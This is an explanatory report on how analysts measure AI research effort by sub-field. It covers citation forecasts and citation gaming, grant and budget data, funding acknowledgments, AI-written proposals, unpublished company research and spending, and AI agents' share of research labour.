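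The check shows that the relationship between the features and later citations is fairly stable. However, the check runs backwards in time, using 2021 equations that a forecaster in 2018 would not have had. The two maps also share the papers from 2017 and 2018. Murdick and Klavans did run the test forwards for total citations, and the equations lost almost none of their accuracy. But totals are easier to predict, since a large community usually stays large.

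### Why predicted citations are not predicted progress

Citation forecasts can help anticipate where research effort will go, but even a perfect forecast would not show how fast AI systems will improve. Citations per paper rise when more people enter a sub-field and cite its existing work, as in the earlier example where they doubled from 20 to 40. A predicted rise may therefore reflect only an expected influx of researchers, and a sub-field can grow without making progress.

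Progress can also occur without many citations. A company may greatly improve its models and publish nothing, and a method that solves a problem may leave researchers little reason to write more papers about it. Conversely, papers can keep citing a benchmark for years because it is too hard for any system to solve.

The model does not measure what AI systems can do. Testing whether predicted citations indicate progress would require comparing them, community by community, with later improvements in performance or efficiency. Murdick and Klavans do not claim to have done this. They say their method can separate areas of higher and lower expected impact but cannot forecast individual breakthroughs or measure scientific quality.

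### Gaming and careless citation

When jobs and grants depend on citations, people have a reason to manufacture them. *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* (2026) describes several methods, including excessive self-citation, cartels whose members cite one another, and "paper mills" that produce fabricated papers in bulk. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024) shows how easy manufacturing citations can be. The researchers invented a scientist and uploaded 20 articles written by ChatGPT to three preprint servers. Google Scholar, a free search engine for research, credited the invented scientist with the citations in those articles. Citations from one server stayed on the scientist's profile even after the articles had disappeared from that server.

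Murdick and Klavans acknowledge the problem and give four reasons why their results should be less vulnerable to it. One is that they study communities rather than individuals, so one person's odd citation habits matter less. This is a good answer to self-citation, but a paper mill that reuses the same reference list could create a community of 25 papers. Another is that they predict impact from 28 features rather than from raw citation counts, but several of those features are based on citations, and so is the outcome the model predicts.

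Their other two reasons concern a ranking of countries by how quickly their researchers move into promising communities. First, the ranking uses only the 10,000 communities with the highest predicted impact and the 10,000 with the lowest, where random errors matter less than in the middle. Deliberate inflation could still push a community into the top group. Second, they compare each country's growth in these communities with its overall growth, which removes constant differences in citation habits but not the effect of a rise in gaming over time. Murdick and Klavans accept that their safeguards are incomplete. They advise checking China's high ranking against other evidence, such as patent licensing and where trained researchers go to work, because Chinese institutions have given researchers strong incentives to collect citations.

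Language models may now distort citations even when authors don't intend to cheat. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found references to non-existent works in nearly 300 papers from language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from a single conference in late 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports fabricated citations in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Invented references usually add nothing to any real paper's count, so their direct effect is small, but they suggest that some authors include references they have never looked up.

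Real references chosen by language models could distort the measures more than fabricated ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the citation sentences from 1,746 papers and asked six models, now superseded, to fill the gaps. The models chose older works, with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors had chosen for the same kind of citation. Between 11% and 17% of the models' citations contrasted with the cited work, compared with 19% of the human authors' citations. The models were given only the neighbouring sentences and a few details about each paper, so authors who check the suggestions may do better. If many authors accept such suggestions unchecked, famous papers will gain citations that reflect the models' bias towards them. Bibliographic coupling would also become less reliable, because papers on different problems would share more of the same well-known references.

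## Grants, budgets and funding acknowledgments

Funding records can show effort before research begins, while citations build up after it is finished. Agencies publish details of individual grants, governments publish budget totals by subject, and authors name their funders in their papers. These records measure different things and get their sub-field labels in different ways.

| Record | What it measures | Who assigns the sub-field |
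|---|---|---|
| Grant database | Money awarded to each project | An analyst or the agency, usually from the title and abstract |
| Budget total | Money for each agency and programme area | Officials at each agency |
| Funding acknowledgment | Papers that name a funder | An analyst, from the paper itself |

### Individual grants

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds most fields of science and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research. Analysts sort these agencies' grants with the same methods they use for papers, and make the same mistakes. In *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things*, Börner, Scrivner and colleagues (2020) searched NSF awards active between 1998 and 2017 for these three subjects.

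| Subject | Awards | Total | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 1,075 | $494m | $460,000 |
| Robotics | 3,074 | $1,375m | $447,000 |
| Internet of things | 348 | $149m | $430,000 |

Robotics appears to have received nearly three times as much as AI. This probably reflects the search terms more than NSF's priorities, since a proposal on computer vision doesn't have to contain the words "artificial intelligence". The rows also overlap. Börner and colleagues report a total of 4,497 awards, but 165 awards matched two subjects and were counted twice, so there were 4,332 different awards.

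NIH sorts its grants by research area, condition and disease. It assigns these categories in bulk once a year, often months after the award, according to Grant Witness' *Added NIH spending category predictions for recent grants* (2026). Grant Witness tracks terminated grants, and many that ended in late 2024 and 2025 had no categories yet. It trained a model on more than 88,000 older grants to predict the missing categories. NIH (2026) also revised its method for fiscal year 2025 to reduce double counting, and warns that some of the lower figures don't reflect actual decreases.

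Outside analysts have found that many NIH grants involve AI. *National Institutes of Health–Funded Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research, 2019‐2023* (Le, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) found that, after adjusting for inflation, funding for AI and machine learning rose by 233% in four years, while NIH's whole budget rose by 12%. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, to flag projects in which AI played a substantive role. The model flagged 9,363 of the 58,746 projects for 2025, or 15.9%. At their average award of $675,129, these projects received about $6.3 billion.

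Sorting such grants into finer categories is harder. *Translatability Analysis of National Institutes of Health–Funded Biomedical Research That Applies Artificial Intelligence* (Eweje, Byun and colleagues, 2022) grouped 16,629 NIH awards by their text. A quarter of the awards fitted no clear group, and agreement with human raters on the rest was only fair to moderate. The groups were also medical applications, such as stroke and Alzheimer's disease, so they are of little use for measuring the balance between computer vision and language processing.

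The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs Fundstat, an experimental collection of government research awards for comparing countries. Its study of AI, published in 2021, used 13 funding databases from eight member countries and the European Union. A project counted as AI if its abstract contained one unambiguous term, such as "machine learning", or two ambiguous ones, such as "neural network", which can also mean a biological network. According to Science|Business' *EU, NIH, NSF are the world's largest public funders of artificial intelligence* (2021), funding rose from $207 million in 2001 to nearly $3.6 billion in 2019. The EU's research programme, NIH and NSF were the largest funders.

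That is a 17-fold increase before inflation, or about 12-fold in real terms if prices rose by 2% a year. Fundstat includes project descriptions as well as amounts, so analysts can split its totals by sub-field with the usual text methods. A newer option is to train a classifier on researchers' own assessments of their projects. Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025) did this for the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals in *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*. The same approach could work for AI sub-fields.

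### Government budgets

The most recent official totals for the United States come from the federal Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which adds up the figures agencies report. NITRD (2026) divides the money into 12 programme areas, including one for AI and one for robotics. Its total for AI is the AI area plus the AI-related part of the other 11 areas.

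| | 2024 (actual) | 2025 (estimate) | 2026 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI | $2,237m | $2,357m | $1,834m |
| AI in other programme areas | $1,674m | $1,834m | $989m |
| **All AI** | **$3,911m** | **$4,191m** | **$2,823m** |
| Robotics | $500m | $428m | $279m |
| Part of robotics counted as AI | $50m | $49m | $26m |

Robotics is the only main sub-field with its own line in NITRD's tables. NITRD's website defines core AI to include machine vision, machine learning and computational linguistics, and the tables don't separate them. Budgets occasionally list a narrower item separately. For example, NIST, the US standards agency, has requested $28 million for 2027 for CAISI, its centre for testing AI models, up from $11 million.

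Even the robotics figures depend on how each agency interprets the definitions. For 2025, the Department of War classed $3.0 million of its $287 million for robotics as AI, or about 1%. NSF classed $21.4 million of its $53.6 million for robotics as AI, or 40%. The two agencies may fund different kinds of robotics, but a gap that wide suggests they also apply different standards.

NIH seems to have calculated its AI spending by applying fixed percentages to each year's budget. In 2024, it classed as AI 40.3% of its spending on large-scale data, 37.7% on human-computer interaction and 24.3% on computing infrastructure. The percentages for 2025 and 2026 are the same to within a tenth of a point. If they are fixed, changes in NIH's AI total reflect changes in its budget and cannot show whether researchers moved towards AI. This also affects the national trend, because NIH accounts for over half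 of the AI money outside the core area.

NITRD's total for AI at NIH in 2025 is $1.26 billion, a fifth of the $6.3 billion implied by Nananukul and Kejriwal's figures. The most likely reason for the gap is that the larger figure includes all the funding for any project in which AI plays a substantive role, even if most of the money pays for laboratory work or clinical trials, while NITRD tries to include only the AI part. NITRD's total is therefore closer in principle to spending on AI research, but it depends on percentages that NIH does not appear to update.

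The apparent 33% fall in 2026 reflects proposed rather than actual spending. About two thirds of it comes from proposed cuts at NSF and NIH. Congress rejected those cuts and funded both agencies at around their 2025 levels, according to George Mason University. Final AI spending in 2026 was therefore probably well above the proposed amount.

Analysts also have to watch for changes in coverage. NITRD's older tables give $3.2 billion for AI in 2023 and $3.0 billion in 2024, a fall of 6%, but the new supplement gives $3.9 billion for 2024. Comparing the older 2023 figure with the newer 2024 one would therefore show a 22% rise. NITRD describes the older series as non-defence spending, while the new one includes about $800 million from the Department of War and its research agency DARPA. This probably explains most of the gap between the two 2024 figures.

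Fundstat's AI study, which ends in 2019 and leaves out China, has no close equivalent to these US figures. To compare Chinese and Western funders on the same basis, analysts have used the funding acknowledgments in papers.

### Funders named in papers

A funding acknowledgment is a statement in a paper naming who paid for the research. It links a funder to finished work, so the funder's support can be classified by the paper's sub-field. It doesn't include the amount, so a travel grant and a five-year award each count as one acknowledgment. A paper can also name several funders.

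*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) used funding acknowledgments to compare six public funders: NSF, NIH, the European Commission, the European Research Council, the National Natural Science Foundation of China and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. CSET had grouped 104.9 million papers into clusters by citations, and the study selected 600 active clusters in which more than half the papers were about AI. These clusters contained about a million papers.

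Only 18 million of the 104.9 million papers had a funder listed. Some of the others had no outside funding, but in many cases the database had not captured the acknowledgment. The gaps vary by subject. Batalis's *Federal funding underpins American research across 'hot' AI + bio research clusters* reports funder data for about a third of papers in 15 fast-growing clusters on AI and biology. In Gnewuch and Ruas's collection of papers from top AI conferences, about 60% had funder data.

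Rahkovsky and colleagues concluded that the missing data made direct comparisons between funders impossible. Instead, they compared each funder with itself:

1. For each of the 600 clusters, they calculated the share of papers that named the funder.
2. They took the median of these 600 shares as the funder's baseline.
3. They treated the funder as a contributor to a cluster if its share there was above the baseline.

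The baseline was 19.3% for China's science foundation, 1.7% for NSF, 1.3% for the European Commission, 1.0% for the Japanese society, 0.4% for NIH and 0.2% for the European Research Council. By design, each funder contributes to about half of the clusters, whatever its size. The result shows where a funder concentrates its support but not how much it gives.

An example shows why this helps with missing data. Suppose a funder supported 10%, 20% and 30% of the papers in three clusters, but the database recorded only half of the papers' acknowledgments of that funder. The measured shares would be 5%, 10% and 15%. The median would fall from 20% to 10%, and the third cluster would still be the only one above it. The method fails if the gaps differ between clusters. If the database recorded half of the acknowledgments in the first two clusters but only a sixth in the third, the measured shares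 would be 5%, 10% and 5%, and the second cluster would look like the funder's main interest.

China's science foundation favoured computer vision. Rahkovsky and colleagues list the five clusters in each sub-field that they expected to grow fastest. The foundation was above its baseline in four of the vision clusters, three of the robotics clusters and one of the language processing clusters. The European funders and the Japanese society put relatively more emphasis on language and robotics. NIH had the largest relative share of papers outside all three sub-fields. Every funder except the Chinese foundation was above its baseline in a cluster on bias and fairness, where Chinese authors contributed only 1% of the papers.

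Part of this pattern probably reflects which sub-fields each country's researchers publish in, as well as what each funder prefers. The Chinese foundation appears on about 70% of AI papers by Chinese authors, so its share of a cluster largely depends on how many of the cluster's authors are Chinese. In ETO's data, China's share of computer vision papers is about twice its share of language papers. The foundation would seem to favour vision even if it supported the same fraction of Chinese papers in every sub-field. Dividing the number of papers it funded in each cluster by the number of Chinese papers there would separate the two effects.

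The Chinese foundation's share of funded papers in the AI clusters was probably much lower than the 75% that Rahkovsky and colleagues report. Its 256,526 papers are 75% of the combined counts for six funders, which exclude all other funders. Across all fields, those other funders appear on 10.5 million papers and the six on 9.2 million.

### Counting a five-year grant

Analysts using grant data must also decide when to count a grant and how much of it to credit to each sub-field. Suppose robotics receives $400,000 in one-year grants every year. In 2021, an agency also awards $1 million over five years to a project that is half robotics and half language processing. An analyst can count the new grant in full in 2021 or spread it over the five years, and can credit robotics with all of it or half. The table shows the resulting totals for robotics, assuming 3% inflation a year.

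| How the grant counts | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 | 2025 in 2020 prices | Real change, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At award, whole | $400,000 | $1,400,000 | $400,000 | $345,000 | −14% |
| At award, split | $400,000 | $900,000 | $400,000 | $345,000 | −14% |
| Spread, whole | $400,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 | $518,000 | +29% |
| Spread, split | $400,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $431,000 | +8% |

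The same grants can show robotics funding falling by 14% or rising by 29%. The result also depends on the starting year. From 2021 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation, funding falls by 71% if each grant is counted in full when awarded and stays level if it is counted year by year.

Spreading a grant over its years and splitting it among its topics comes closest to measuring the work done each year. The total at award is more useful as an early sign of where researchers are about to work. Crediting each topic with the whole grant shows how much funding goes to grants that involve the topic, but it counts the same money more than once, just as whole counting does with papers. In the example, robotics and language processing would together be credited with $2 million from a $1 million grant.

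US budget statistics similarly distinguish obligations, which are legal commitments to pay, from outlays, which are the payments themselves. Instrument Business Outlook's *Federal R&D Obligations for the NIH Decline in FY24* notes that obligations can cover several years. The difference matters when an agency ends a grant early. If the agency in the example ended the project after two years, a count at award would still show $1 million, although the researchers had received only $400,000.

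The choice of price index can also change a long-run trend. Sekar and Angert (2025), in *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*, adjust NIH's budget with an index of biomedical research costs. On that measure, funding in 2025 was 8.8% below its 2003 peak, even though it rose faster than inflation every year from 2016 to 2023. That index may be a poor fit for AI laboratories, which spend more on computing and hire from a different job market.

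### Proposals written with AI

Most methods for sorting grants rely on abstracts, which researchers increasingly write with language models. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied how the use of these models relates to what proposals say and which ones succeed. They obtained about 5,700 confidential proposals, including unsuccessful ones, from two US universities to NSF and NIH, and added about 131,000 public awards from 2021 to 2025.

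To estimate how much of the text came from a language model, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common, and compared how often words appeared in the two versions. They treated later abstracts as a mixture:

observed frequency = (1 − α) × frequency in human sentences + α × frequency in rewritten sentences

Here α is the share of sentences that a language model wrote or changed. If a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of rewritten ones and 1.4% of the sentences in new abstracts, α is 10%. The actual method uses many words to find the most likely value of α. The estimates rose sharply from 2023. Abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of a language model and another with α around 10% to 15%.

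Qian and colleagues then used embeddings to measure how far each abstract was from everything the same agency had funded the previous year. Proposals by the same researcher tended to be closer to recently funded work when the researcher relied more on a language model. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of α lowered an award's rank for distinctiveness by about 5 percentile points at NSF and 4 at NIH.

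At NIH, the same difference in α was associated with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of funding and about 5% more papers in the first year or two, but with no clear increase in highly cited papers. Neither association appeared at NSF. These are correlations, and researchers may use language models more for projects that were already conventional. The distinctiveness result also disappeared when Qian and colleagues produced the rewritten text with a Gemini model instead of GPT-3.5. They suggest this is because GPT-3.5 better matches what researchers were using at the time. That is plausible, but the finding is less secure because it depends on the choice of model.

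In a side test, Qian and colleagues measured the distinctiveness of 2021 abstracts before and after GPT-3.5 rewrote them, and the average barely changed. This suggests that an embedding-based classifier of grants could be fairly robust to changes in style. The evidence is indirect, because two proposals on different topics can be equally far from an agency's past grants, and so equally distinctive. A better check would classify both versions of each abstract and count how many change sub-field.

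Keyword searches are more easily distorted, because a language model might add fashionable terms that the researcher would have left out. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 grants belong to a sub-field, and a search finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, for a total of 890. If extra buzzwords raised that 1% to 3%, the total would be 1,070. The sub-field would seem to have grown by 20%, even though its actual number of grants had not changed.

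The effect may also differ between fields. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, searched 221,425 funded abstracts for 68 words and phrases that language models overuse. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder. At NSF, computer science had one of the largest increases and geosciences one of the smallest. These differences could distort a comparison of AI with other subjects even if the average error across all grants stayed small.

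Analysts cannot easily correct for this by measuring AI use and adjusting the counts. In 2026, the marker words became less common at NSF and the British funder, while their use kept rising at NIH. Naser notes that newer models may use fewer of these words and that writers may have learned to avoid them. NIH applicants have a particular reason to avoid them, since the agency said in July 2025 that it would not consider proposals "substantially developed by AI" to be the applicants' original work.

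If language models lead researchers to propose projects like those an agency has just funded, and not just to use similar wording, a rise in grants on a popular topic may reflect a real shift in effort. Comparing the grants with the resulting papers would show whether the researchers did the work they described.

### What a dollar buys

Equal funding does not mean equal amounts of research. For a single grant, a rough conversion is

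researcher-years = (grant − overheads − equipment − computing) ÷ annual cost of a researcher

Suppose two projects each receive $1 million, pay $300,000 in overheads and employ researchers who cost $100,000 a year. A theory project that spends $50,000 on computing can pay for 6.5 researcher-years, while a robotics project that spends $300,000 on machines can pay for only 4. Robots and computing are research inputs too, but estimating the number of researchers from these grants would give the wrong ratio between the two sub-fields.

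Large computing projects make the problem worse. The US budget request for 2027 includes $1.2 billion for AI at the Department of Energy, part of which would support seven AI supercomputers (Government Executive, 2026). That is more than twice the $560 million that NITRD reports for the department in 2025. Even if Congress approved the full amount, the number of people doing AI research there would probably not double.

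Average awards also vary by type of work. Among the AI projects that Nananukul and Kejriwal found, those that mainly combined and synthesised data received $816,000 on average, and those that mainly predicted risks received $695,000. The difference could reflect larger teams, costlier data or larger equipment budgets, but the award records don't show which. Output per dollar varies even more. In the awards that Eweje and colleagues studied, AI research on types of dementia other than Alzheimer's disease received 609 citations a year per $1 million, compared with 135 for research on neural circuits. Differences in citation habits may explain much of that gap, but it is still a reason not to treat a dollar as a fixed unit of research.

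Converting budgets to dollars at market exchange rates understates effort in countries where salaries are low, because a dollar there pays for more of a researcher's time. The understatement may be smaller for a sub-field that buys most of its equipment on the world market.

### Does money lead or follow?

Funding and publications often rise together, but that doesn't show which causes which. Rahkovsky and colleagues ask whether funders start the activity in a cluster or "ride an existing wave", and leave the question open.

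Funding for a topic can grow without anyone at the agency deciding to favour it. Suppose an agency receives 100 proposals on language models one year and funds one in five, making 20 grants. If researchers send 200 such proposals the next year and the success rate stays the same, the number of grants doubles to 40. The extra money helps researchers do the work, but it is a result of their increased interest in the topic.

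Timing gives some evidence of whether grants drive a topic's growth or follow it. In older NSF and NIH grants, Qian and colleagues found that the number of papers per grant usually peaked two to four years after the grant started. If grants were driving a topic's growth, most of the increase in papers should come after the increase in grants. An increase in papers that came first would suggest that the agency was following the topic's growth. But even when grants increase first, the agency may have correctly guessed which topic was about to grow.

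A stronger test would compare researchers whose proposals narrowly won funding with those whose proposals narrowly missed it. If both groups later worked on the topic at similar rates, the grants would explain little of its growth. Public databases usually omit unsuccessful proposals, so this test needs confidential records like those Qian and colleagues obtained. Until someone runs this test on AI sub-fields, a forecaster can use a rise in grants as a sign that more work is coming, but should not assume that doubling the grants would double the work.

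## Research that companies do not publish

AI companies pay for most of their research from revenue and investors' money, so grant databases do not include it. Papers cover only the part that companies choose to release.

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had at least one industry author in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Neither figure measures companies' share of research effort, because a very large model takes a lot of computing power but not necessarily many researchers, and one industry author is enough to put a mostly academic paper in the 38%. Gnewuch and Ruas found that only about 10% of conference papers acknowledged company funding. But an analyst who relied on papers alone would conclude that universities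 do most AI research, even though companies build nearly all the largest models.

### Limits on publication

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and method, and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. In a publication count, the report has the same weight as one that gives all of these details.

Google DeepMind, which had a long tradition of open research, had introduced stricter rules on publishing by April 2025. The Financial Times reported the change based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces some of the details. DeepMind holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six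 months, and researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. Google researchers published the original one in 2017, and most language models now use its design.

An embargo lowers a company's annual paper count only temporarily, but an approval process that blocks papers lowers it for as long as the blocking continues. Suppose a company finishes 100 strategic papers a year at a steady pace and introduces a six-month embargo on 1 January. It releases 50 papers that year and 100 the next, so its research output appears to halve and then double, even though it finished 100 papers in both years. If reviewers also block 30 papers a year, the count settles at 70.

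More direct evidence of unpublished research comes from a study of Anthropic by METR, a model-evaluation organisation. METR spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is accurate, Anthropic has valuable research knowledge that paper counts cannot include. Readers cannot tell from the redactions how much it has, and some redactions may concern business plans rather than research results.

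### A flat paper count

Suppose a company completes 100 research projects in one year and publishes 60% of them, one paper each. Three years later it completes 200 projects and publishes 30%. Its paper count is 60 in both years, even though its research has doubled.

Comparing the company with universities makes the error worse. If universities publish 90% of their projects and grow from 600 projects to 900, their papers rise from 540 to 810. The company's share of all papers falls from 10% to 6.9%, while its share of all projects rises from 14% to 18%.

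A publication count can also distort the balance between sub-fields within a company, as it can for safety research. If the company publishes a larger fraction of its robotics projects than of its language projects, robotics will look like a bigger part of its research than it is.

### Companies that still publish

The trend towards secrecy is uneven. Meta described its Llama 3 models in a long technical paper in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the training method for its R1 model in *Nature* in 2025. Finke counted 233 papers from 2023 to January 2026 in Google DeepMind's own index, or roughly 75 a year.

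In October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day after finding a sign error and revised 14 others, so the release contained at least 17 manuscripts. Mathematicians can check and build on this work, but it belongs to mathematics, and readers can't learn from a proof how OpenAI trained the model that found it.

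The ratio of papers to staff is hard to interpret as a measure of a company's openness. Google DeepMind has thousands of staff, so 75 papers a year would be far less than one per ten people. However, the index may be incomplete, and many of the staff are not researchers. Papers about large models also have very long author lists. The Llama 3 paper has more than 500 authors but counts once, the same as a paper by one doctoral student. A falling ratio could therefore mean that a company has become more secretive, or that its researchers have moved from small projects to large ones.

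### Substitutes for papers

Published papers cover only part of companies' research, so analysts look for other records of it. Most of these records measure a company's size better than they show which problems its researchers work on.

| Substitute | What it measures | Can analysts divide it by sub-field? |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) expense in securities filings | Accounting cost of all R&D at the company | Rarely |
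| Estimates of spending on staff and computing | Main costs at a few AI companies | No |
| Staff profiles | People, job titles and past employers | Partly |
| Job advertisements | Posts the company wants to fill | Partly |
| Patents | Inventions the company chose to protect | Yes, by patent class |

Auditors check the annual R&D figure in a company's securities filings, but at a large technology company that figure covers far more than AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $49 billion of R&D expense for 2024, which paid for work on Search, Android phones and self-driving cars as well as Google DeepMind. R&D expense also lags behind equipment purchases, because companies spread the cost of chips and buildings over several years. If a company bought twice as many chips this year, only part of the increase would appear in this year's expenses.

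Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* breaks down spending at three companies that mainly develop AI. For MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, it uses the documents they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For Anthropic, it uses press reports of the company's projections. A loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion implies expenses of $9.7 billion. A gross margin of 40% implies that running models for customers cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Training cost a reported $4.1 billion, which leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

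| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D computing | $4,100m (42%) | $142m (45%) | $183m (59%) |
| Computing for customers | $2,700m (28%) | $38m (12%) | $9m (3%) |
| Staff | $2,900m (30%), with other costs | $48m (15%) | $72m (23%) |
| Other | – | $86m (27%) | $48m (15%) |

R&D computing cost about three times as much as staff at MiniMax and two and a half times as much at Z.ai. The staff figures probably include people in sales and administration, so the gap between research computing and research salaries is wider. A headcount would leave out the largest research cost at both companies. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative, and three companies are too few to represent the industry.

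Released models don't reveal this spending either. Analysts can often estimate how much computing power went into training a released model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compared such estimates with companies' R&D computing costs. It matched each company's costs with the models released one quarter later, since companies pay for the work before they release the result. More than half of the money went on work other than the final training runs, such as smaller experiments, which estimates based on released models leave out.

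Companies' total computing costs are easier to find than the portion spent on research, and they are growing very quickly. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, Epoch AI reports. But a growing share of these totals may go to serving customers. If Anthropic had doubled its 2025 computing budget of $6.8 billion and spent all the extra money on answering customers' requests, its research computing would not have grown. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate the computing power that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI each use, on owned or rented chips.

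None of these totals shows how a company divides its computing power among problems, and the division can change within days. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. In the following week, the computing it allocated to those models for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed computing went to other models, according to its September report *Research acceleration* (2026). This shift would barely show in a quarterly spending figure. OpenAI evidently has the records to break down its research computing by project, but outsiders see them only when the company publishes them.

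### Investment is not research spending

The money that AI companies raise is a poor proxy for research effort, because a company may hold it for years or spend it on something else. News reports still often use it to measure how much is going into AI. Anthropic's figures, which became public when it prepared to sell shares on the stock market, show how large the difference between money raised and research effort can be.

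| Anthropic | Amount |
|---|---|
| Raised from investors before the share sale | $141 billion |
| Cash still on hand | $131 billion |
| New shares offered in November 2026 | $56–63 billion |
| Future purchase and lease commitments | $895 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure expense, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion |
| R&D computing, all of 2025 (estimate) | $4.1 billion |

The first two figures come from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) points out that only Google and Berkshire Hathaway, among companies that are not banks, held more cash than Anthropic by the end of June 2026. The estimated total expenses for 2025, $9.7 billion, were only 7% of the money Anthropic had raised by the time of the filing.

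In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic offers about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which adds to its available cash. If an analyst counted the proceeds as 2026 research spending, effort would seem to jump in November, when the company had received the money but not yet used it.

Spending commitments are an even less direct measure of current research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) describes obligations to buy and lease capacity in the future, which Anthropic will need for customers as well as research. Even the expense figure for the first half of 2026, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), combines spending on customers and research.

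A company's losses are also a poor guide to its research spending. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 came from revaluing convertible notes after its shares rose in value. Its cash flow in the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion, so the loss was not an excess of research spending over revenue.

### Staff profiles, job advertisements and patents

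Professional profiles and job advertisements can reveal work that companies do not publish. Fortune (2026) reports figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks where AI researchers and advanced engineers work. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Such moves can lower the number of papers without reducing effort. If 100 researchers move to a company that publishes half as much of their work, they will publish half as many papers even if they keep studying the same problems.

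Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. That is plausible, but the two changes happened at about the same time, and researchers also move for pay, computing power or more interesting projects.

Analysts can sort profiles into sub-fields by job title, listed skills and earlier papers. This works better for a "robotics engineer" than for a "member of technical staff", a title that OpenAI and Anthropic give to people doing very different work. Earlier papers can also be out of date. A researcher who published on computer vision at university may now train language models but would still be counted under vision. People also update their profiles late or not at all.

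Epoch AI archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings every day. Postings usually describe the work in more detail than profiles do, so a classifier can sort them by sub-field, and they appear before the new staff start. But they show what a company wants to add, not what it already has. One posting may lead to ten hires or none, and a company can move 50 language researchers to robotics without posting a job. A sudden increase in robotics postings therefore suggests new interest, but a lack of postings is weak evidence that nothing is happening.

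Patents are easier to sort by sub-field because patent offices assign each application to technical classes. These include separate classes for image recognition, language processing and robot arms, though not for AI safety. Most applications become public after 18 months, so patent data lag behind current research. A larger problem is that patent counts may overstate robotics compared with language models, even when companies put the same effort into both. A company gains little from patenting a training technique if it cannot tell whether rivals are using it, and the application would reveal the technique to them. Robot hardware is easier to inspect, so companies have more reason to patent it.

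### AI systems as research labour

Headcounts now omit the work done by AI agents, as well as the computing behind research. These agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They write code, run experiments and monitor training at the companies that develop them. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked, according to the company's September report. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

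In November, OpenAI published another report called *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". According to The Rundown AI, agents averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher per day in October, after an elevenfold increase. The median researcher's daily use cost $2,400 at OpenAI's customer prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. This fits Epoch AI's estimate that the cost has been doubling about every month. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

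At $2,400 a day, 250 working days would cost $600,000 per researcher. OpenAI probably pays less to run its models than its customers do, so the true cost would be lower. This cost is also already part of the company's computing bill, so adding it to R&D computing would count it twice.

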